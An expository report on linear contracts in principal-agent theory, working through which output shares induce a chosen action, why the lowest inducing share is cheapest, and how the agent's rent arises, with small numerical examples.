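# Linear contracts in principal-agent problems: which output shares induce a chosen action, and which is cheapest

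## The model: paying for hidden work with a share of the output

In a linear contract, one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, a fixed share α of whatever output occurs, with α between 0 and 1. For example, a company might pay a salesperson 10 per cent of the revenue from the orders he brings in, so that an order worth 500 earns him 50. The company sets the share, and the salesperson then decides how hard to work. A larger share gives him more reason to work hard but leaves the company less of the revenue. The theory of linear contracts is about which shares lead the agent to choose the work that the principal wants, and which of those shares costs her least.

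Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, describe a salesperson who decides how much effort to spend on promoting each of a firm's products, some of which have better margins than others. The firm pays for orders because it can count them but cannot see the effort behind them. Economists call the salesperson's choice a hidden action and the resulting conflict moral hazard. The agent (the salesperson) bears the cost of the work while the output goes to the principal (the firm), so without a suitable contract he has little reason to do much of it. Other examples, from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper for Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström's economics prize, include a chief executive working for a board of directors and a lawyer working for a client. An action also counts as hidden if the principal sees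 it but no court could verify it, because she then cannot write a contract that depends on it.

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, notes that real estate agents and salespeople earn commissions without an upper limit, while executives often have bonuses that rise in a straight line only between a floor and a cap. He also cites research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein on sales in the electronics industry, where independent representatives were paid entirely by commission and the manufacturers' own sales staff were paid fixed wages. Firms tended to use employed staff where performance was hard to evaluate. The model below assumes that the principal can measure the output, so it fits the independent representatives better than the employed staff.

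There is good evidence that pay of this kind changes how people work. The Academy's paper cites Edward Lazear's study of an auto glass company that switched from fixed pay to piece rates, a set amount per unit of work. Output per worker rose by 44 per cent. About half of the gain came from the average worker doing more, and the rest from more productive people choosing to work there.

### Actions, outputs and the order of events

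The agent has n possible actions, numbered 1 to n. Action i has a cost c_i, which the agent alone bears. This cost includes his time and effort as well as any expenses. Each action also has a probability distribution over the possible outputs, because output depends partly on luck. For example, a diligent salesperson can have a bad month. An output is a nonnegative number that measures how much what the agent produces is worth to the principal.

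The principal first commits to a contract that specifies a payment for each possible output. She has to commit because, once the work is done, she would prefer to keep the whole output. The agent then accepts or refuses the contract. If he accepts, he chooses an action, which the principal does not observe. Chance then determines the output, with probabilities that depend on the action. The principal receives the output and pays the agent the amount the contract specifies for it.

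Both parties know all the costs and probabilities when they sign. As Holmström points out, the principal can therefore predict what the agent will do under any contract. She still cannot make the payment depend on his action.

The rest of this report uses an example, small enough to work by hand, from *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026). The possible outputs are 0, 1 and 7, and the agent has three actions.

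| Action | Chance of output 0 | Chance of output 1 | Chance of output 7 | Expected output R_i | Cost c_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 | 2 |

The expected output R_i is the average value to the principal of what action i produces. To find it, multiply each output by its probability and add the results:

R_2 = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 7 = 4

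R_3 = 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 7 = 36/6 = 6

In the salesperson's case, action 1 might be staying at home, action 2 making the usual calls, and action 3 preparing carefully for each call. The principal can infer action 1 from an output of 0, but can't tell actions 2 and 3 apart with certainty from an output of 1 or 7. An output of 1, for example, is three times as likely after the usual calls as after careful preparation, but either action can produce it.

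### The two payoffs under a share

In general, a contract can attach any payment to any output. Suppose the principal pays 0, 1 and 3 for outputs of 0, 1 and 7. The agent expects a payment of 0 from action 1, 2 from action 2 and 8/3 from action 3. After subtracting his costs, he is left with 0, 1 and 2/3, so he chooses action 2, and the principal keeps 4 − 2 = 2 on average.

A linear contract ties all these payments to a single number. If an output is worth r, the agent receives αr. Since he receives the same fraction of every output, his expected payment is the same fraction of the expected output, αR_i, whatever the probabilities behind R_i. The two payoffs from action i are therefore:

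- for the agent, αR_i − c_i
- for the principal, (1 − α)R_i

The agent's and principal's payoffs add up to (αR_i − c_i) + (R_i − αR_i) = R_i − c_i. Economists call this sum welfare. In the example it is 0 for action 1, 3 for action 2 and 4 for action 3. Because α cancels out, it determines only how the two divide welfare for a given action. It affects the amount of welfare only through the agent's choice of action.

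At a share of 0.4, the agent's payoffs from the three actions are 0, 0.6 and 0.4, so he chooses action 2. The principal would prefer action 3, which would leave her 3.6 instead of 2.4. They disagree because the agent bears the whole cost of the extra work but gets only two fifths of the extra output, while the principal bears none of that cost directly. If she raises the share to 0.6, his payoffs become 0, 1.4 and 1.6, and he switches to action 3. Welfare rises from 3 to 4, but her own payoff is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, the same as before, so the agent gets the whole gain. She therefore has reason to look for a smaller share that still induces action 3.

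If the share is 1, the agent's payoff is R_i − c_i, which is the welfare of the action. He therefore picks the action with the highest welfare, and the principal gets nothing.

Under a linear contract, both parties' payoffs depend on an action only through its expected output and cost, as Dütting and Talgam-Cohen (2019) stress in their tutorial *Contract Theory*. Take a fourth action that costs 1 and produces 7 with probability 4/7 and 0 otherwise. Its cost and its expected output of 4 are the same as for action 2, so both parties are indifferent between the two actions under any share. They would not be indifferent under the payments 0, 1 and 3, because the agent's expected payment would be about 1.71 for the new action and 2 for action 2. For linear contracts, the example can therefore be described by three pairs of expected output and cost, (0, 0), (4, 1) and (6, 2).

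### What the agent accepts and what he chooses

Using averages this way assumes that both parties are risk neutral, meaning that they care about the expected amount of money and not how much it varies. At a share of 0.5, action 2 pays the agent 0.5 or 3.5 with equal probability. A risk-neutral agent values that gamble the same as a certain payment of 2.

An action is incentive compatible under a contract if it gives the agent at least as much expected utility as any other action on his list. For a share α and a target action i, the condition is

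αR_i − c_i ≥ αR_k − c_k for every other action k.

A contract induces, or implements, an action when the agent chooses that action under the contract. In the example, a share of 0.4 induces only action 2, and a share of 0.6 induces only action 3. Each action has its own range of shares that induce it, derived in the next section.

The agent can also turn the contract down. The participation constraint, often called individual rationality, requires that he expect at least as much from the contract as from refusing it, which here gives him zero. A contract can make an action the agent's best choice and still fail this constraint. If action 1 did not exist and the share were 0.2, the agent would get −0.2 from action 2 and −0.8 from action 3, so he would prefer action 2 to action 3 but refuse the contract.

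The participation constraint needs no separate check because action 1 costs the agent nothing. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) follows the common practice of assuming such an action, which in effect means the agent can always do nothing. Action 1 gives him αR_1, which cannot be negative because neither the share α nor the output R_1 can be. An incentive compatible action gives him at least as much as action 1, so any share that satisfies the incentive condition also satisfies the participation constraint.

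The argument works only under limited liability, the rule that the agent never pays the principal. A linear contract always satisfies this rule, because a share of a non-negative output is never negative. The rule does restrict contracts in general, since it prevents the principal from selling the whole project to the agent for a fee.

At a share of exactly 0.5, actions 2 and 3 both give the agent a payoff of 1, while the principal gets 2 from action 2 and 3 from action 3. By convention, an agent with several equally good best actions picks the one the principal prefers, so here he takes action 3. *Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström, 1979) already adopted this convention in a footnote, and it is a weaker assumption than it seems. At a share of 0.51 the agent gets 1.04 from action 2 and 1.06 from action 3, so he strictly prefers action 3, and the principal's expected payment rises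 only from 3 to 3.06. She could make the extra payment as small as she liked by choosing a share closer to 0.5. Without the convention, though, there would be no lowest share that induces action 3, because any share above 0.5 could be lowered slightly and still work. Some economists reach the same result by including a recommended action in the contract and assuming the agent follows it if he can do no better.

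### Where the question comes from

In his account of the field's origins, Holmström credits James Mirrlees with the first general study, in the mid-1970s, of how to motivate an agent whose work the principal cannot see. Mirrlees treated the agent as choosing a probability distribution over outputs, which is why each action in the table above is a row of probabilities. Joseph Stiglitz was the first to study linear incentives, in a 1975 paper on sharecropping, where a tenant farmer gives the landlord part of the crop.

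Holmström's 1979 article set out the problem in the form later authors adopted. The principal chooses a payment rule and an action together to maximise her expected utility, subject to the participation constraint and to the condition that the action is the agent's best choice. Holmström's agent is risk averse, so the principal has to compensate him for the risk he bears when his pay depends on a noisy output. The best rule balances that expense against the incentive. In the model used here, the agent is risk neutral, and the difficulty comes from limited liability instead.

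The condition that the action be the agent's best choice is awkward to handle mathematically. Most economists of the time replaced it with a weaker one, that the agent's utility be at a stationary point, where a small change of effort neither helps nor hurts him. Such a point need not be his best choice, and Mirrlees showed that the shortcut is invalid in general. Hart and Grossman (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, avoided it by splitting the problem in two:

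1. For each action separately, find the cheapest payment rule that induces it.
2. Compare the actions, each at its own cheapest payment, and choose the one that leaves the principal most.

The split helps because the agent's choice jumps from one action to another as the contract changes, which makes it hard to search through contracts directly. Once the target action is chosen, the incentive condition is a fixed list of inequalities, one for each alternative action. Grossman and Hart showed that the first step is then a convex programming problem, a minimisation in which any local minimum is also the overall minimum. This requires that the agent's attitude to income risk not depend on his action, which holds here because his cost is subtracted from his pay. When the agent is risk neutral and has finitely many actions, the problem simplifies further to a linear program.

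Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen applied this approach to linear contracts, which they chose for being simple and widely used. Holmström warns that an analysis which fixes the form of pay in advance cannot explain why different forms occur in different settings, and may hide some of the trade-offs. But fixing the form makes the first step much simpler. For each action, the principal has to find only the smallest share α_i at which the agent will choose it, instead of a separate payment for every output. The second step is then to compare (1 − α_i)R_i across the actions that some share can induce.

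## Which shares make the target action the agent's best choice

Suppose the principal wants the agent to choose one particular action, the target action i. She can check the incentive condition against one alternative at a time. For an alternative j it is

αR_i − c_i ≥ αR_j − c_j.

Collecting the outputs on one side and the costs on the other gives

α(R_i − R_j) ≥ c_i − c_j.

The left side is the extra pay the agent expects from choosing i instead of j, and the right side is the extra cost he bears. Dividing both sides by R_i − R_j reverses the inequality if R_i − R_j is negative, so the result depends on which action has the higher output.

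### Floors and ceilings

An action j with a lower output than the target puts a floor under the share:

α ≥ (c_i − c_j)/(R_i − R_j).

An action j with a higher output puts a ceiling on it:

α ≤ (c_j − c_i)/(R_j − R_i).

If the two outputs are equal, α drops out and the condition is c_i ≤ c_j. The agent's pay is then the same from both actions, so he prefers the one with the lower cost at every share.

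Both fractions are the extra cost per extra unit of output when the agent moves from the less productive action to the more productive one. He receives α for each extra unit, so he gains from the move if α is above the fraction and loses if it is below. The share has to be high enough that he doesn't lose by moving up to the target from any less productive action, and low enough that he doesn't gain by moving beyond it. In the running example, going from action 2 to action 3 adds 2 units of output and 1 unit of cost, so the fraction is 1/2. A share of 0.4 is below that, so he stayed at action 2 rather than moving to action 3.

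Two further limits apply. The agent refuses the contract unless αR_i ≥ c_i, which for an action with positive output means a share of at least c_i/R_i. An action with no output and no cost would set exactly this floor, so refusing the contract can count as one more action on the list. When the list already contains a free action, as in the running example, participation adds nothing new. The share must also lie between 0 and 1. The two ends of the range are therefore:

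- L_i, the largest of 0 and all the floors
- U_i, the smallest of 1 and all the ceilings

If no action with the same output has a lower cost, the target action is incentive compatible exactly at the shares from L_i to U_i. Under this condition, some share induces it if and only if L_i ≤ U_i.

Here is the calculation for the three actions of the running example, which have outputs 0, 4 and 6 and costs 0, 1 and 2.

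| Target | Floors | Ceilings | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | none | 1/4 (action 2), 1/3 (action 3) | 0 to 1/4 |
| Action 2 | 1/4 (action 1) | 1/2 (action 3) | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Action 3 | 1/3 (action 1), 1/2 (action 2) | none | 1/2 to 1 |

The share must be high enough for the agent to prefer action 3 both to doing nothing and to action 2, and the second requirement sets the higher minimum. At a share of 0.4, the agent would expect to receive 2.4 from action 3 and spend 2, but he would still gain more from action 2. The principal has to pay enough to make the target action better than the agent's best alternative, which is usually more than enough to make it better than doing nothing.

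An action can be out of reach in two ways. If a more productive action costs less than the target, the ceiling is negative and no share satisfies it. If a less productive action has higher welfare than the target, the floor is above 1, because (c_i − c_j)/(R_i − R_j) exceeds 1 exactly when the extra work costs more than it produces. Suppose the salesperson could also work through the weekend, for an output of 6.5 at a cost of 3. Compared with action 3, this adds 0.5 to output and 1 to cost, so the floor is 2, and the agent would work weekends only if the firm paid him at least twice the value of his sales.

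Each new action adds an inequality and removes none, so it can narrow the range of shares that induces an existing action but never widen it. Suppose the salesperson discovers a method that produces 5 at a cost of 1.2. Comparing action 3 with this method gives a floor of (2 − 1.2)/(6 − 5) = 0.8, so action 3's range shrinks from 1/2–1 to 0.8–1. Action 2 now has a ceiling of (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 4) = 0.2, which is below its floor of 1/4, so no share induces it any more. If the firm still offered 0.5 to induce action 3, the salesperson would use the new method, which leaves him 1.3 instead of 1.

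### Why the inducing shares have no gaps

The shares that make an action incentive compatible always form an interval, which may be a single point or empty. There are two short proofs, one of which follows from the formulas for L_i and U_i. Each floor is a lower bound on the share, and each ceiling is an upper bound. A share therefore satisfies all of them exactly when it is at or above the highest floor and at or below the lowest ceiling.

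The other proof uses the fact that utility differences are linear in α. Write the agent's gain from choosing i over j as

D_j(α) = α(R_i − R_j) − (c_i − c_j).

Suppose that i is incentive compatible at two shares, α and β, so that D_j(α) and D_j(β) are both nonnegative. Any share between them equals tα + (1 − t)β for some t between 0 and 1. Because D_j is linear in the share,

D_j(tα + (1 − t)β) = tD_j(α) + (1 − t)D_j(β),

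which is nonnegative too. The same holds for every alternative j, so i is incentive compatible at the share in between. This argument never divides by anything and doesn't depend on which action has the higher output. It also works for an infinite list, such as an agent who can choose any number of hours.

If a firm knows that shares of 0.3 and 0.45 both lead its salesperson to make the usual calls, it can be sure that 0.4 does too. As the firm raises the share, the salesperson will never give up one way of working and later go back to it.

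### The upper envelope

A diagram introduced by Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen shows the ranges of shares that induce each action. The horizontal axis is the share α, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the agent's expected utility. *The Complexity of Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2020) describes each action's utility, αR_i − c_i, as a straight line that starts at −c_i when the share is 0 and ends at R_i − c_i, the action's welfare, when the share is 1. The slope is the expected output R_i, so a productive but costly action has a line that starts low and climbs steeply.

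In the running example, the line for action 1 lies flat along the horizontal axis. The line for action 2 climbs from −1 to 3, and the line for action 3 climbs from −2 to 4. At each share the agent picks the action whose line is highest there. The path he follows is the upper envelope:

1. From 0 to 1/4 the envelope is the flat line of action 1, and the agent's utility is 0.
2. From 1/4 to 1/2 it follows the line of action 2 with slope 4, up to a utility of 1.
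3. From 1/2 to 1 it follows the line of action 3 with slope 6, up to a utility of 4.

The kinks at 1/4 and 1/2 are the breakpoints, the shares at which the agent's best choice switches. Each action's segment of the envelope lies directly above the range of shares for which that action is best. Because the agent always has some best action, the ranges together cover every share from 0 to 1. There are at most as many ranges as actions, and fewer if some action's line lies entirely below the envelope.

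*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives a second example. A project is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent's three actions succeed with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 and cost 0, 1/6 and 1/2. The step from probability 0 to 1/2 costs 1/6, so the breakpoint is (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3. The step from 1/2 to 1 costs a further 1/3, so the breakpoint is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. The second step requires twice the share because it adds the same expected output at twice the cost.

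With many actions it would be tedious to compare every pair. Feldman (2025), in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, gives a procedure that avoids this. Start with the agent's best actions at two shares, such as 0 and 1, and compute the share at which he would be indifferent between those two actions. If no other action is better for him at that share, it is a breakpoint. If some other action is better, repeat the calculation on each side of that share. In the running example, the best actions at 0 and 1 are actions 1 and 3, which tie at 1/3. There they both give the agent 0, while action 2 gives him 1/3. The procedure therefore splits in two. Actions 1 and 2 tie at 1/4, actions 2 and 3 tie at 1/2, and at neither of these shares does the remaining action do better, so both are breakpoints. (In one place Feldman prints the fraction for a breakpoint upside down, with output over cost. The procedure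 itself has it the right way up.)

### What happens as the share rises

An upper envelope of straight lines is convex, meaning that it never gets less steep from left to right. The slopes are outputs, so the actions appear along it in order of output. The same fact follows from the incentive conditions alone, and the algebra gives the order of costs and welfare as well. Suppose the agent chooses action h at a share α and action k at a higher share β. Then

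αR_h − c_h ≥ αR_k − c_k

βR_k − c_k ≥ βR_h − c_h.

Add the two inequalities. The costs cancel, and what remains is

(β − α)(R_k − R_h) ≥ 0.

Since β is larger than α, R_k ≥ R_h, so output is at least as high at the higher share. Rearranging the condition at the lower share gives c_k − c_h ≥ α(R_k − R_h) ≥ 0, so the action's cost is at least as high too. Rearranging the condition at the higher share gives c_k − c_h ≤ β(R_k − R_h). Because β is at most 1, the extra cost is no more than the extra output, so welfare is also at least as high. In the running example, as the share rises, output goes from 0 to 4 to 6, cost from 0 to 1 to 2, and welfare from 0 to 3 to 4.

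Only the step about welfare needs the share to be at most 1. If the salesperson can work weekends for an output of 6.5 and a cost of 3, a share above 2 would get him to do so, and welfare would fall from 4 to 3.5. Up to a share of 1, raising the share never increases output at the expense of welfare, but the principal keeps a smaller fraction of the output. A higher share also doesn't always increase output, since raising it from 0.3 to 0.45 leaves the salesperson making the same calls for more money.

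At a share of 1, the agent picks the action with the highest welfare, so that action is last on the envelope and its range always ends at 1. It is the only action that some share is certain to induce, whatever else is on the list. Less productive actions with lower welfare set floors below 1, and more productive ones with lower welfare set ceilings above 1, so a share of 1 satisfies every condition.

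The order of actions also simplifies the formulas for L_i and U_i. Suppose the range of shares that induce action i has positive length and starts above 0. At shares just below L_i, the agent chooses an action h with lower output. At L_i he is indifferent between h and i, so L_i = (c_i − c_h)/(R_i − R_h), and no other action gives a higher lower bound. Similarly, U_i is the share at which he is indifferent between i and the next action on the envelope. Once the principal knows which actions are on the envelope, she needs only the target's two neighbours to calculate its range. This is why *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* can give the lowest share for each action as a single fraction.

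Because of the neighbour property, a principal can gain by changing the share over time when the agent adjusts slowly. Guruganesh and colleagues study an agent who works for the same principal over many rounds and responds to the average share offered so far. This average moves gradually, so the agent cannot skip an action as it rises or falls. In their example, the principal offers slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and nothing after that. The agent starts with the action that always succeeds. When the pay stops, he switches to the action that succeeds half the time and keeps taking it, unpaid, until the end. The principal earns about 5/12 per round, compared with 1/3 from the best fixed share. An agent who responded only to the current share would go straight from the action that always succeeds to doing nothing.

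### Cost plotted against output

A second diagram shows the same information as the envelope diagram, but draws each action as a point instead of a line, with expected output on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical axis. The actions in the running example are at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (6, 2). A share is a slope in this diagram, rather than a position along the axis.

At a share α, the combinations of output R and cost c that give the agent utility u satisfy αR − c = u, or c = αR − u. This is a straight line with slope α, and a higher utility means a lower line. The agent's best action is therefore the last of the points that a line of slope α touches as it slides down. In that position, the line is a supporting line, meaning that it passes through at least one of the points and no point lies below it.

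A share therefore makes an action incentive compatible exactly when a line with that slope passes through the action's point and has no other point beneath it. Such a line exists only if the point is on the lower convex boundary of the set, which is the path of a string pulled tight against the points from below. In the running example, the boundary goes from (0, 0) to (4, 1) with a slope of 1/4 and then to (6, 2) with a slope of 1/2. A line through (4, 1) has neither of the other points beneath it if its slope is between 1/4 and 1/2, inclusive, so this is the range of action 2. In general, L_i is the slope of the boundary just to the left of the point and U_i is the slope just to the right. Where the boundary ends, or its slope falls outside 0 to 1, the limits of 0 and 1 apply instead.

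A linear contract can induce an action exactly when the action's point lies on the lower convex boundary and some supporting line through it has a slope between 0 and 1. Refusing the contract counts as a point at (0, 0). The weekend work at (6.5, 3) is on the boundary, but no linear contract can induce it because the slope leading up to it is 2.

Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, use this diagram to reduce an agent's list of actions to one cost curve, the lower convex boundary. Points above the curve don't affect which linear contract the principal offers, so she can delete them. Deng and Li also let the agent choose between actions at random, which makes the boundary points between two actions available to him. For example, tossing a coin between actions 2 and 3 gives an expected output of 5 at an expected cost of 1.5. This mixture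 has a floor of 1/2 against action 2 and a ceiling of 1/2 against action 3. Its range is therefore the single share 1/2, at which actions 2 and 3 are already equally good for the agent, so mixing doesn't change the ranges of the original actions.

When the agent can choose any level of effort, the boundary may be a smooth curve. Each action is then induced by a single share, equal to the slope of the cost curve at that action, instead of a range of shares. Suppose that producing an output of R costs R²/16, for any R between 0 and 8, so the slope at R is R/8. An output of 4 costs 1, the same as action 2 in the running example, but now only a share of 1/2 induces it. At 1/4, which is enough in the running example, the agent would cut his output to 2, because he can now reduce his effort slightly instead of having to choose between action 2 and doing nothing. *Distributional Robustness of Linear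 Contracts* (2026) extends the condition to an agent who produces several kinds of output at once. The principal sets a separate share for each kind, and the shares that induce a given action equal the gradient of the cost function there, which is its slope with respect to each kind of output.

### An action that no share induces

Some actions that look reasonable are not the agent's best choice at any share. Dütting and colleagues give an example in the appendix to *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*. The agent has three actions, which produce outputs of 1, 3 and 6 with certainty and cost 0, 1 and 2. Each costlier action produces more output and raises welfare, from 1 to 2 to 4. Yet no share induces the output of 3, because the share would have to be at least (1 − 0)/(3 − 1) = 1/2 to keep the agent from settling for an output of 1, and at most (2 − 1)/(6 − 3) = 1/3 to keep him from going on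 to 6.

| Share | Output 1, cost 0 | Output 3, cost 1 | Output 6, cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

At a share of 1/3, the agent is indifferent between producing 3 and producing 6, but he prefers producing 1 to both. At 1/2, he is indifferent between producing 1 and producing 3, but he prefers producing 6 to both. Dütting and colleagues use the example to show that the share at which two actions tie need not induce either of them. The only breakpoint is at 2/5, where the agent switches directly from producing 1 to producing 6.

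The neighbour formula therefore works only with neighbours on the envelope. The next output below 6 is 3, and comparing only those two actions would give a minimum share of 1/3 for inducing an output of 6. The correct minimum is 2/5, which comes from comparing the output of 6 with the output of 1.

In the cost diagram, the point (3, 1) lies above the straight line from (1, 0) to (6, 2). Producing 1 with probability 3/5 and 6 with probability 2/5 gives an average output of 3/5 + 12/5 = 3, the same as the middle action, but an average cost of 2/5 × 2 = 0.8 instead of 1. At any share α, the same weighted average of the agent's payoffs from the two end actions is 3α − 0.8, while his payoff from the middle action is 3α − 1, which is 0.2 less. At least one end action gives him a payoff no lower than the average, so at every share, even if he cannot mix, at least one end action is better for him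 than the middle one by 0.2 or more.

The same reasoning applies to any list of actions, and it works in both directions. If some mixture of other actions matches the target's output at a lower cost, no share induces the target. Conversely, suppose the range is empty because a floor s from a less productive action a is higher than a ceiling t from a more productive action b. Mix a and b so that their average output equals R_i. The cost of the mixture works out as

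c_i − m(s − t), where m = (R_i − R_a)(R_b − R_i)/(R_b − R_a).

Since m is positive and s is larger than t, the mixture costs less than the target. In the example, m is 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 and s − t is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so the saving is 0.2, as before. The saving is also the amount by which the target's cost must fall before any share can make it incentive compatible. If the cost of the middle action fell by 0.2 to 0.8, a share of exactly 2/5 would make it incentive compatible, and at any lower cost a range of shares would.

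A nonlinear contract can induce the middle action. Suppose the principal pays 1 if the output is 3 and nothing otherwise. The agent then gets 0 from producing 1, 0 from producing 3 and −2 from producing 6. He is indifferent between 1 and 3 and chooses 3, which the principal prefers because it leaves her 2 instead of 1. A linear contract cannot do this, because a share that pays 1 for an output of 3 also pays 2 for an output of 6. The nonlinear contract works because only the middle action produces an output of 3, and a mixture of the other two matches it only on average. Without the restriction to linear contracts, the test for whether an action can be induced compares whole probability distributions. The principal loses nothing by giving up on the middle action here, since a share of 2/5 induces the output of 6 and leaves her 3.6, more than the middle action produces in total.

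## Why the lowest share in the range costs the principal least

Suppose the principal wants action i and knows that its range runs from L_i to U_i. Any share in the range leads the agent to the same action, so the expected output is R_i whichever share she picks. Her expected payment is αR_i, which is the share times a fixed number, so it is smallest when the share is smallest:

minimum payment = L_i × R_i.

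If the principal pays L_i, the lowest share that induces action i, she keeps (1 − L_i)R_i. In the running example, action 2 produces 4 and has a range of 1/4 to 1/2, so it costs her between 1 and 2. Action 3 produces 6 and has a range of 1/2 to 1, so it costs her between 3 and 6. If action 2 is a salesperson making the usual calls, a firm that pays 45 per cent spends 1.8, when a share of 25 per cent would have induced the same work for 1.

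Dütting and colleagues note that within the range of shares that induce action i, the principal's payoff falls at the rate R_i as the share rises. Each extra percentage point costs her 0.04 when the agent takes action 2 and 0.06 when he takes action 3.

The argument relies only on the agent behaving the same way throughout the range, so it also works when he chooses a whole plan instead of a single action. *Contract Design for Sequential Actions* (2024) covers an agent who acts in several steps, and *Designing Exploration Contracts* (2024) covers one who follows a policy for exploring his options. In both cases his plan changes at only finitely many shares. From one such share to the next, the lowest is best for the principal, so she can find the best linear contract by checking the shares at which the plan changes.

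The lowest share that induces a given action is the cheapest linear way to get that action, but a lower share does not always leave the principal better off. At a share of 0.45, the agent takes action 2, output is 4, and she pays him 1.8 and keeps 2.2. If she raises the share to 0.5, he takes action 3, output rises to 6, and she pays him 3 and keeps 3. This comparison covers only linear contracts, and some other payment rule may induce the same action for less.

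### Cost and rent

The agent's cost is c_i, so the minimum payment splits into two parts:

L_i × R_i = c_i + rent.

The agent's rent is his expected payment minus his cost, L_iR_i − c_i. This is his expected utility at the share L_i, so it equals the height of the upper envelope there.

| Target | Lowest share | Minimum payment | Cost | Rent | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
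| Action 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Action 3 | 1/2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The principal keeps 3 from either action at the lowest share that induces it, so the agent receives the extra unit of welfare from action 3 as rent.

The rent can also be read off the agent's output curve, which shows how much he produces at each share. In the running example the curve is a staircase: 0 up to a share of 1/4, then 4 up to 1/2, then 6. Each step is the slope of the upper envelope over the same stretch of shares. The envelope starts at a height of 0, because an agent who receives nothing can do no better than the free action. From there it rises by slope times distance on each stretch, so its height at L_i is the area under the staircase from 0 to L_i:

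rent = ∫ R(α) dα, from α = 0 to α = L_i,

where R(α) is the output the agent produces at share α. For action 3 the area is 0 × 1/4 + 4 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1. For action 2 it is 0 × 1/4 = 0.

This formula follows from the envelope theorem. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) applies the theorem to agents whose costs the principal does not know, where the integral runs over the agent's possible costs instead of over the share.

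The area is the extra amount the principal pays for output the agent was already willing to produce. The agent will produce the first 4 units for a quarter of their value. The next 2 units cost him 1, so he wants half of their value. A linear contract pays the same share on every unit, so when the principal raises the share to one half to get the last 2 units, she also pays an extra quarter on the first 4, which comes to 1.

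The agent's rent therefore depends on what else he could do. At L_i he is indifferent between the target and h, the action before it on the envelope, so his rent is what h would give him at the same share, L_iR_h − c_h. At a share of 1/2, action 2 would give him 2 − 1 = 1, so action 3 must give him at least 1 too. If action 2 did not exist, a share of 1/3 would induce action 3 for a payment of 2, exactly its cost. Action 2 thus adds 1 to the payment needed to induce action 3, even though the principal doesn't want the agent to take it. At L_2 the agent earns no rent from action 2, because the action before it is doing nothing, which gives him 0 at any share.

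The rent is larger when the agent has a better alternative. The salesperson's new method, which produces 5 at a cost of 1.2, raises the lowest share for action 3 to 0.8. This increases the minimum payment for action 3 from 3 to 4.8 and the rent from 1 to 2.8.

An agent can also earn rent on output he would produce for nothing. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, the agent can produce an output of 1 for free or an output of 3 at a cost of 4/3. The lowest share that induces the higher output is (4/3)/(3 − 1) = 2/3, so the principal pays 2. After his cost, the agent keeps a rent of 2/3, which equals his share of the unit he would have produced for free. The principal keeps 1, the same as if she had paid nothing and accepted the lower output.

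When the agent can choose any level of effort, he always has a slightly easier alternative, and this raises his rent. With the cost curve R²/16 from the previous section, he produces 8α at share α. An output of 4 costs him 1, as action 2 does, but inducing it now takes a share of 1/2, so the principal pays him 2. His rent is the area under his output curve up to that share, which is a triangle of area 1/2 × 1/2 × 4 = 1, or half of the payment.

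Because the agent's rent depends on his alternatives, he can gain by influencing what the principal believes about them. In Deng and Li's model, he chooses which actions to reveal, and the principal designs her contract as if the list were complete. He must then do what she expects, since she would notice if the outputs didn't match. Suppose the salesperson has the new method and the firm knows it. The firm's best share is then 1.2/5 = 0.24, which induces the new method and leaves the firm 3.8 and him no rent. If he hides the method, the firm sees only the three original actions, and shares of 1/4 and 1/2 both leave it 3. Deng and Li assume that an indifferent principal picks the contract the agent prefers, so the firm offers 1/2 and he earns a rent of 1.

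Deng and Li prove that, when the principal can check the costs an agent reports, an agent who chooses well which actions to list can always secure at least 1/e, about 37 per cent, of the highest welfare that any of his actions could produce. If she cannot check the costs, he can take all of that welfare. In the running example, he would list only the free action and action 3, and say that action 3 costs 6. The firm would then expect to keep nothing whichever action it induced, so by the same tie rule it would pay him 6 for work that costs him 2. Both results assume the principal never suspects that the list is incomplete or the costs inflated.

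### Ties at the lowest share

Because the agent is indifferent at L_i, unless L_i is 0, the minimum payment depends on how he breaks the tie.

If the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, he takes the tied action with the higher output, because at any share below 1 the principal keeps more of a larger output. He takes action 2 rather than action 1 at a share of 1/4, and action 3 rather than action 2 at 1/2, so he chooses action 2 at every share from 1/4 up to, but not including, 1/2. Feldman therefore treats the ranges as half-open intervals that include their lower ends but not their upper ends, except that the last one also includes the share of 1. The principal can pay as little as 1 for action 2, and she always pays less than 2 for it.

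If the agent had to strictly prefer an action to take it, action 3 would have no lowest share. Its minimum payment of 3 would become an infimum, a bound the payment could get arbitrarily close to but not reach. Action 1 would still have a lowest share, 0, because at that share the agent strictly prefers doing nothing to working for no pay.

A slightly higher share does not always make the agent strictly prefer the target action, although economists defend the tie-breaking convention on the grounds that it does. Suppose the agent's three actions have outputs of 0, 2 and 4 and costs of 0, 1 and 2. He weakly prefers the middle action to the first only at shares of at least 1/2, and to the third only at shares of at most 1/2, so its range is the single share 1/2. At that share all three actions give the agent 0, and they leave the principal 0, 1 and 2. He breaks the tie in her favour and takes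 the third. Above 1/2 he strictly prefers the third action, and below 1/2 he strictly prefers the first. The middle action is therefore incentive compatible at 1/2, but no linear contract induces it.
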